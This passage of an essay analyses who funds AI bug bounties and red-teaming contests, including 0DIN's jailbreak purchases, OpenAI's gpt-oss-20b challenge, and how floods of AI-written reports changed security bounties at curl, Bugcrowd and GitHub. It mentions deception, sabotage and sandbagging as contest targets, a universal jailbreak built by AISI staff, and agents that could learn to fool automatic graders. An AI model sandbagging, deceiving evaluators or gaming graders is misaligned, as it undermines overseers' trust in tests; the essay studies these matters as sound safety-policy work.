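A company that buys flaws may also profit from delays in fixing them. 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program* advertises "real-time GenAI intelligence" on emerging threats. If customers pay for such warnings, a flaw is worth most to the company selling them while it is unfixed and few people know about it. For example, a buyer that pays $1,000 for a jailbreak and earns $300 a month from alerts about it while it works would break even in the fourth month and gain from every further month without a fix. Nothing suggests that 0DIN holds back reports for this reason, and its commitment to contact developers makes that harder. But its terms set no deadline for making contact, and adding one would place very little burden on an honest buyer.

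### Public and non-profit sponsors

The US Defense Department has paid for reports of bias in models it did not build. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office planned two bias bounties, and the first ran from January 29 to February 27, 2024, according to MeriTalk (2024). Participants tested open-source chatbots and needed no coding experience. MilitarySpot reported that the department funded the rewards and ConductorAI-Bugcrowd, a contractor partnership, scored the entries.

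Craig Martell, who led the office, said the outcome "could powerfully impact future DOD AI policies and adoption", quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). The department does not appear to have published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether they influenced its AI policies or adoption.

The same office later worked with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence to test three well-known language models for two uses in military medicine. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that testers found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, including demographic biases that could affect military healthcare. Officials gave few details of the findings. Governments that fund such tests don't always publish the results, and a defence ministry has its own reasons for secrecy.

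The Defense Department has one advantage over most outside payers because it buys software. If it finds that a model works badly for some patients, it can choose another model or use none for that task, even if the developer never fixes the flaw. A charity with the same evidence can only try to persuade the developer or warn the public.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shared the cost of Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest with developers. Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors* says the two companies' money helped raise the prize pool to $170,000. OpenAI was also a sponsor. This joint funding made it possible to compare developers, but it left them some control over what Gray Swan published about their models.

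AISI later drew on its experience judging that contest to write advice on safeguard bounties with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Professional Security. The two bodies supported such bounties but warned that handling the reports could be expensive. They also advised developers to deal with known weaknesses before opening a program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They left open what incentives participants need and how organisations should work together on attacks that succeed against several models.

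Some non-profit programs use the word "bounty" for work other than finding flaws in a product. Humane Intelligence offered $10,000 in its first bias bounty to people who built a model to predict whether a prompt would bring out bias, misdirection or factual errors. A sponsor can score such predictions automatically, which avoids many of the arguments over individual reports. But participants had no reason to investigate how a particular product treats its users. AISI has run a similar scheme that paid people to build tests of autonomous systems.

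Running these programs can strain a small organisation. Humane Intelligence closed its last self-hosted bounty in November 2025, according to its *You can help fix AI*. It decided to move the program to Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, partly to lower costs and standardise scoring (Humane Intelligence's *Programs and services*). It also expected the move to let it release more results under open licences.

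A contest to find flaws in other companies' products can be very cheap. In November 2023, Penn State University asked its students and staff for prompts that exposed bias in popular AI tools. The top prize was $1,000, according to Penn State's *Bias-a-thon*. Penn State's *Competition helps expose demographic and cultural biases in generative AI tools* includes pictures from the image generator Midjourney, which showed almost exclusively younger white men when asked for computer scientists winning an award. The university could name Midjourney and publish the pictures, but had no way to change the product itself.

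### Access, fixes and legal risk

A developer that cooperates with outside testers can do far more with what they find. OpenAI set up special configurations of its products for AISI, which sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI reported that some led it to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain classifiers. A university or private buyer usually has to test the public version, often without knowing which safeguard stopped an attack or whether the company has since changed it.

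An outside payer also can't give researchers permission to test someone else's servers. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model for a 0DIN bounty still depends on the developer's terms and any safe harbor it offers for jailbreaks. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for security researchers, notes that the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research does not bind courts or affect state law. Britain still has no statutory defence for such research. Someone who tests a downloaded copy of an open-weight model on their own computer avoids most of this legal risk, and no company can end the study by closing their account.

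Third-party money may also let developers avoid a cost they ought to bear. 0DIN's terms allow a developer to receive a full report on its own model and list no fee. If OpenAI or Google could rely on Mozilla to buy ordinary jailbreaks, they would have less reason to pay for them. This is a small concern for now, because neither company's public program pays for ordinary jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge

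A developer that pays for the tests itself can also choose a broad scope. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) announced a $500,000 prize fund for people who found new safety problems. The contest covered the smaller model and ran from August 5 to August 26, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025).

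In *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), OpenAI offered ten prizes of $50,000, and each team could submit up to five findings. OpenAI wanted evidence of deception, sabotage and "sandbagging", which means hiding an ability during a test. It also wanted to know whether the model behaved differently when it seemed to recognise a test. Most company policies on AI flaws don't mention such tendencies.

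Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 for severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and insight into method. They also graded the whole report for clarity. The highest score for reproducibility required an automatic test that showed the problem in several variations. An entrant could therefore benefit from spending a week on careful measurement, which a bounty paid only to the first finder would discourage. The contest is good evidence that a company can run a paid competition for model tendencies, but not that the judges ranked the entries correctly.

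Three of the seven judges worked for OpenAI. The others included researchers from Anthropic, the UK institute and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. People outside the company therefore had a substantial say in the decisions, unlike in most developers' bounties.

The scoring still favoured some harms over others. A problem that affected a very small group got 1 point for breadth, while one that affected millions got 5. A duplicate of a known problem got nothing for novelty, however well the entrant measured it. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) objected that the contest gave little emphasis to familiar harms such as misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Weedon also wanted OpenAI to explain which findings led to changes and which it merely recorded. The second criticism seems stronger,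 because a contest can reasonably specialise in new problems, but nobody can judge its value without knowing what the company did with the results.

More than 5,900 people took part and over 600 entries competed, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). The prize money works out at less than $833 per entry, and fewer than one entry in 60 won a prize. One winner was Holistic AI (2025), which sells software for managing AI risks and worked with University College London. Its team found weaknesses that appeared when the model worked as an agent but not when they tested it alone.

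Palisade Research's bounty for misbehaving agents, which ran at about the same time, is a rough comparison. OpenAI's prize fund was 133 times what Palisade paid out, but OpenAI received only about twice as many submissions. Submission counts don't measure the work put into each entry, and OpenAI's larger prizes may have bought more of it, since OpenAI required a detailed report and Palisade wanted examples that would catch the public's attention.

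OpenAI promised to publish a report and a set of tests based on the confirmed findings, but it is unclear whether either has appeared. Participants were free to publish, and several did. OpenAI's biology bounty is far more secretive, but a way to get instructions for a biological weapon would also help a criminal much more than an example of a model cheating on a test.

### Flaws in models that nobody can recall

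Unlike with a hosted model, OpenAI cannot add safeguards to copies of the gpt-oss models or revoke access once they are released, as its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges. The findings from the gpt-oss challenge could still help OpenAI improve its next model and help people who use the current one understand its flaws. OpenAI was in effect paying for knowledge of flaws it could not fully fix, as Brundage and colleagues had recommended in 2020.

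Attackers can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, but the contest excluded any method that altered the model's parameters. OpenAI had tested this threat separately by retraining the larger model for biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even then the model stayed below its threshold for "High" capability. The exclusion was sensible if entrants would only have shown that retraining removes refusals, which OpenAI already knew. But a bounty with this rule provides little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

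Coordinated disclosure is also harder for open-weight models. A researcher who finds a flaw in ChatGPT can report it privately to OpenAI, but thousands of organisations may run the same open-weight model without the developer knowing who they are. Warning them all means warning the public, including attackers. If the researcher tells only the developer, a hospital running the model may never hear about the flaw.

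The hospital may also be unable to fix the flaw. It could add a filter, switch models or wait for a new version, but it probably has nobody who can retrain the model. Even confirming the flaw can be difficult. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, ndurner, a participant who received an honorable mention, reported that results for gpt-oss varied widely between hosting companies and from one run to the next. A flaw that a researcher found on one host's version might therefore not appear on the hospital's.

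Rewards for flaws in the newest open-weight models are uncertain. 0DIN's June list included Meta's Llama 4 but named no model from Mistral, DeepSeek or the Kimi family. However, it had an entry for "Other Models", and the October terms cover commonly used open models in general, so a researcher who finds a flaw in a DeepSeek model could send 0DIN a summary and ask whether it qualifies. The list predates Amazon's Ergo and Mistral Large 4, so it can't be used to tell whether 0DIN would pay for flaws in them.

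A government can test such a model without the developer's help. *Policy Pulse* reported that the US institute CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. That evaluation measured the model's abilities rather than collecting reports of its flaws.

### Who could pay

The companies that run an open-weight model are the obvious ones to fund bounties for it, because they would benefit from warnings about its flaws. Suppose 200 companies run the same model and a warning about a certain flaw would be worth $500 to each. The warning would be worth $100,000 in total, but no single company would offer a $25,000 bounty for it. If they split the bounty equally, each would pay $125.

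Such a pool would struggle to raise money. Once it published a warning, companies that had paid nothing would benefit as much as those that had paid, so each would prefer to let the others pay. The pool could send warnings only to members, but then a hospital that couldn't afford to join would remain exposed. Cloud companies that host many open models might be more willing to pay, since there are fewer of them and each could protect many customers with one filter.

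Developers could also fund a joint bounty, much as several helped pay for Gray Swan's contests. This would suit jailbreaks that work on many models, which no single developer wants to pay for alone. But the sponsors could still keep embarrassing subjects out of scope. An independent board could choose the subjects instead, but a developer that disliked its choices could stop contributing. To prevent this, developers would have to commit several years of funding before the board chose any subjects.

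A government has more money and can require companies to contribute. It could pay for reports of bias or misleading advice that developers exclude from their own bounties, and for flaws in open-weight models whose makers won't pay. The main objection is that taxpayers would cover testing costs for some very rich companies, which might then cut their own programs. The government could reduce that problem by charging a developer for each confirmed flaw in its products, though it would be harder to charge a foreign developer that gives its model away.

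An intelligence agency that ran the bounty would also have a conflict of interest, since it might want to keep a useful flaw secret for its own operations. A civilian testing body with a legal duty to notify developers would be safer.

Charities are freer to investigate harms that companies and governments would rather ignore, but they have less money. Humane Intelligence's $10,000 was a fiftieth of the gpt-oss prize fund. A charity that depends on grants may also not be able to promise that its bounty will still exist next year, which gives researchers little reason to develop specialised skills for it.

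Public bodies can avoid some of these problems by paying for the work in advance. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes grants of up to £200,000 for researchers anywhere in the world. Governments can also employ testers. *Policy Pulse* reports that AISI's staff developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks in six hours of expert work. Grants and salaries suit long studies of bias, but the funder has to choose the right people and questions beforehand. They don't reward people outside the funded group who find a problem, such as a nurse who notices that a hospital chatbot keeps giving one group of patients worse advice.

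## What the flood of AI-written reports did to security bounties

Whoever funds a bounty has to pay someone to read the reports. The effort of writing a report used to limit how many came in, but in 2025 and 2026 AI made reports almost effortless to write, while checking them stayed slow. Security programs faced this problem first, and their experience gives some idea of what bounties for AI models can expect.

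### Worthless reports

curl is a free data-transfer program installed on billions of devices. Its bounty paid from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a talk by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who estimated that one report in six had once revealed a real security flaw. By early 2026 it was one in 20 or 30. One report included a convincing record of a debugging session, but the session was fake and the supposedly faulty function did not exist.

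Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. curl ended its bounty in January 2026. Stenberg had conceded in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that this would put off some highly skilled researchers and might not stop the bad reports, because many of the people sending them sincerely thought they were helping. In early February he wrote that ending the bounty "may not make much difference".

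In March 2026, Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by 334% in three weeks. Computing reported that most of the reports were false or low quality. Bugcrowd blamed novices with AI tools, automated systems that sent reports in bulk, and security firms that used several accounts to submit thin reports and train their AI on the verdicts. Lower rewards would do little to deter those firms, since they want the verdicts.

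Bugcrowd's figure covers a short spike, and the company did not say how many of the reports were valid. Most reports earn nothing even in ordinary times. Sophos, a security company, has paid for 19% of the submissions to its bounty program since 2017 (1,343 of 7,091).

### Real flaws in large numbers

curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, apparently without bringing back the payments, and the reports improved. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, reports that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities recovered to 15% or 16% while the number of reports doubled. Posting as bagder, Stenberg explained that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). In October, in *ignore the slop* (2026), he wrote that worthless reports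 had practically disappeared since the spring, and that every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

After curl stopped paying for reports, it got more of them, and they were better. The tools improved at about the same time, so we can't tell from this what the bounty had been worth. But ending a bounty won't necessarily stop a flood of reports once searching for bugs takes almost no effort.

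Better reports can also mean more work. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says each report takes hours to days, and the better ones take longer. Suppose a worthless report takes one hour to dismiss and a plausible one takes eight hours to assess. If one report in 25 is real and the rest are worthless, curl would spend 32 hours for each real vulnerability. If every report is plausible and one in six describes a real vulnerability, it would spend 48 hours.

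Many of the plausible reports describe real bugs that pose little security risk. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that scans open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and the last was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities was low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as one.

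Elsewhere, AI has found serious flaws on a scale that no bounty has approached. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic itself had found another 5,500 by October by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical. By comparison, Google's main bounty program produced 957 confirmed bugs in two years, but only in Google's products.

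Such totals depend partly on who confirms the findings. Outside security firms confirmed 91% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, while curl's maintainers confirmed 11% of theirs. curl is unusually well tested, which probably explains some of the gap. Its maintainers also consider whether a flaw could hurt anyone in practice, and they have to fix the flaws.

Whoever runs the AI can check more of its findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

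### The new rules and whom they keep out

Most programs responded by making it harder to submit a report. The table draws on the rules that Oyama and colleagues collected and on announcements by Bugcrowd and GitHub.

| Rule | Example | Whom it can keep out besides spammers |
|---|---|---|
| Required proof | GitHub wants a working demonstration of harm | People who can't demonstrate the harm without a real attack |
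| Deposit | Cantina keeps the money if a report is spam | People with little money or no ordinary bank account |
| Cap | Immunefi allows new users one report a day until one earns a reward | Newcomers with several findings |
| Reputation gate | The Node.js program blocks people with no track record | All newcomers |
| Identity check | Bugcrowd requires one for the bounties it manages | People who need to stay anonymous |
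| Private tier | GitHub pays more to researchers who qualify | Skilled people who are new to GitHub |

Requiring proof should screen out reports of imaginary bugs, but it can also lead reviewers to reject reports from careful people. Oyama and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys. Reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that only an actual attack could have provided. Requiring proof is also becoming less effective at screening reports. Stenberg notes that producing a demonstration was once a complicated part of a researcher's work and now takes "just a prompt or two".

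Rules based on a researcher's record can flag honest people who are just unlucky. Bugcrowd reviews any account that submits ten invalid reports in a row. If one in six of a researcher's reports is valid on average, there is a 16% chance that their first ten are all invalid. Bugcrowd reserves its 30-day suspension for accounts that sent AI-generated or automated reports without checking them properly, so unlucky but honest researchers avoid suspension if the reviewers judge correctly.

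GitHub combined several of these rules. In May 2026, it began requiring a working demonstration and replaced payment for minor findings with company merchandise. In July, GitHub (2026) announced a private tier and allowed researchers without a sufficient record at most four initial submissions. The Hacker News calculated in *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) that public rewards would fall by at least half at every severity level.

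| Severity | Public reward | Private reward | Findings needed to qualify for the private tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

This rewards quality over volume, but it also gives some newcomers a reason to withhold findings. Someone with two critical vulnerabilities could report one for $10,000, qualify for the private tier, and then report the other for at least $30,000. Waiting would earn them at least $20,000 more, but the second vulnerability would stay unfixed in the meantime. GitHub could prevent this by paying the difference on recent findings when someone qualifies.

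curl took a different approach. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg (2026) wrote that the maintainers recovered and that no emergency arose, though he could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. From October 26 it began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. More than 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity, so the change covers most of the work but not the most dangerous flaws.

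### What entry barriers cost the vendor

Oyama and colleagues use an economic model to ask when such barriers pay off. They start from Gal-Or and colleagues' race between researchers and attackers and add two costs. Researchers pay a participation cost, such as the time needed to prepare a proof, and join only if their expected payoff covers it. The vendor pays a triage cost that rises with the researchers' total effort. Its expected cost from severe bugs is

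C = K(m·A·D + n·P·p) + β·n·α

As in the original model, K is the chance that a severe bug remains at release, and each of n experts searches with effort α and has a chance P of being first and earning the bounty p. The other symbols are

- m, the number of attackers
- A, the chance that a given attacker finds the bug first
- D, the damage an attack does
- β, the triage cost for each unit of search effort.

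A stricter rule raises researchers' participation cost, so some leave. Attackers never submit reports, so the rule doesn't raise their costs, and they face fewer rivals. The table shows the result in one of Oyama and colleagues' examples, with β at 0.20. Costs are in arbitrary units, and the breakdown follows from the probabilities they report.

| | Before the stricter rule | After it |
|---|---|---|
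| Expert researchers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Expected damage from attacks | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Expected bounty payments | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Triage | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Total cost | 14.95 | 15.01 |

The vendor saves about 3.5 on bounties and triage but loses slightly more than that to attacks. If triage cost twice as much, the same rule would leave the vendor better off by about 1.05. The rule breaks even at a β of about 0.21, which rises to 0.85 if an attack does 100 units of damage instead of 30. Companies that would lose more from attacks therefore have less reason to discourage researchers.

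A platform might not notice the harm, because each remaining expert's chance of finding the bug first rises from 1.7% to 2.3% even as the group finds less.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the vendor keeping its bounty fixed when the rule changes. If the vendor could adjust the bounty, the stricter rule would never help it in the main example, because it could reduce the number of researchers by paying less. The result also depends on researchers and attackers looking for the same bugs. If they mostly look for different ones, losing researchers does less harm. A lower estimate of what attackers gain can move the break-even point well below 0.21, which would make the rule in the table worthwhile.

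The model's biggest omission is worthless reports, which the rules were meant to stop, so it understates the benefit of barriers during a spike like Bugcrowd's. It fits curl's later situation better, because most reports there describe real problems and take a long time to assess.

Oyama and colleagues also offer a test vendors can apply to their own records. A rule has helped if it saved more on triage and bounties than the damage from one attack multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a rule saves $300,000 and the vendor receives two fewer valid severe reports. If an attack would cost $100,000, the rule has helped. If an attack would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may never find those two bugs.

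### What carries over to AI models

AI can generate jailbreak attempts as easily as it writes bug reports, but some jailbreaks are much easier to check. When a bounty has a fixed list of forbidden questions, an automatic grader can score the answers without a person reading each one. Triage then takes less work than it does at curl, so there is less reason to restrict who can take part.

Automatic graders make mistakes, though, and agents can make enough attempts to exploit them. If a grader wrongly passes one failed attempt in 1,000, a person who fails 500 times will probably get at most one false pass, while an agent that fails a million times will get about 1,000, which someone will have to review. An agent that keeps adjusting its attempts until one passes may also learn to fool the grader without getting any dangerous help from the model.

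Reports of bias or misleading advice are more likely to cause a flood like curl's. An AI tool can produce a long statistical report on a chatbot in minutes, but a reviewer may need days to repeat the tests and decide whether the reported difference matters. Many of these reports would probably be accurate but minor, like the scanner's 36 ordinary bugs. A company that received hundreds of them might further restrict its bounty to flaws a program can check, leaving even less money for subjects most bounties already exclude. Requiring a test that the company can run automatically, as Palisade did, would reduce the work without excluding those subjects.

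The pressure to reduce reports can also affect which AI flaws count. Under GitHub's May rules, prompt injection is the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the AI tool the malicious content. This excludes many reports that depend on the victim being careless. It also excludes cases where a user asks an assistant to analyse unfamiliar code, which is one of the reasons people use such assistants.

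Bugcrowd and GitHub both let researchers use AI but hold a person responsible for the result. Since spring 2026, Bugcrowd, whose clients include OpenAI, has required submissions to all its programs to come through a browser with a check that a human is present. It opposes banning AI-written reports, arguing that detectors make too many mistakes and that some of the best research now uses AI.

It is less clear how jailbreak bounties and prize competitions treat agents that search for attacks on their own. Checking submissions would do little to limit such an agent, which can make thousands of attempts before a person submits anything. Competitions that pay for each success are the most vulnerable, because one entrant's agent could win much of the prize money with variations on a single attack. Paying only once for each distinct technique would reduce that advantage and still let entrants use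 agents to find new techniques.
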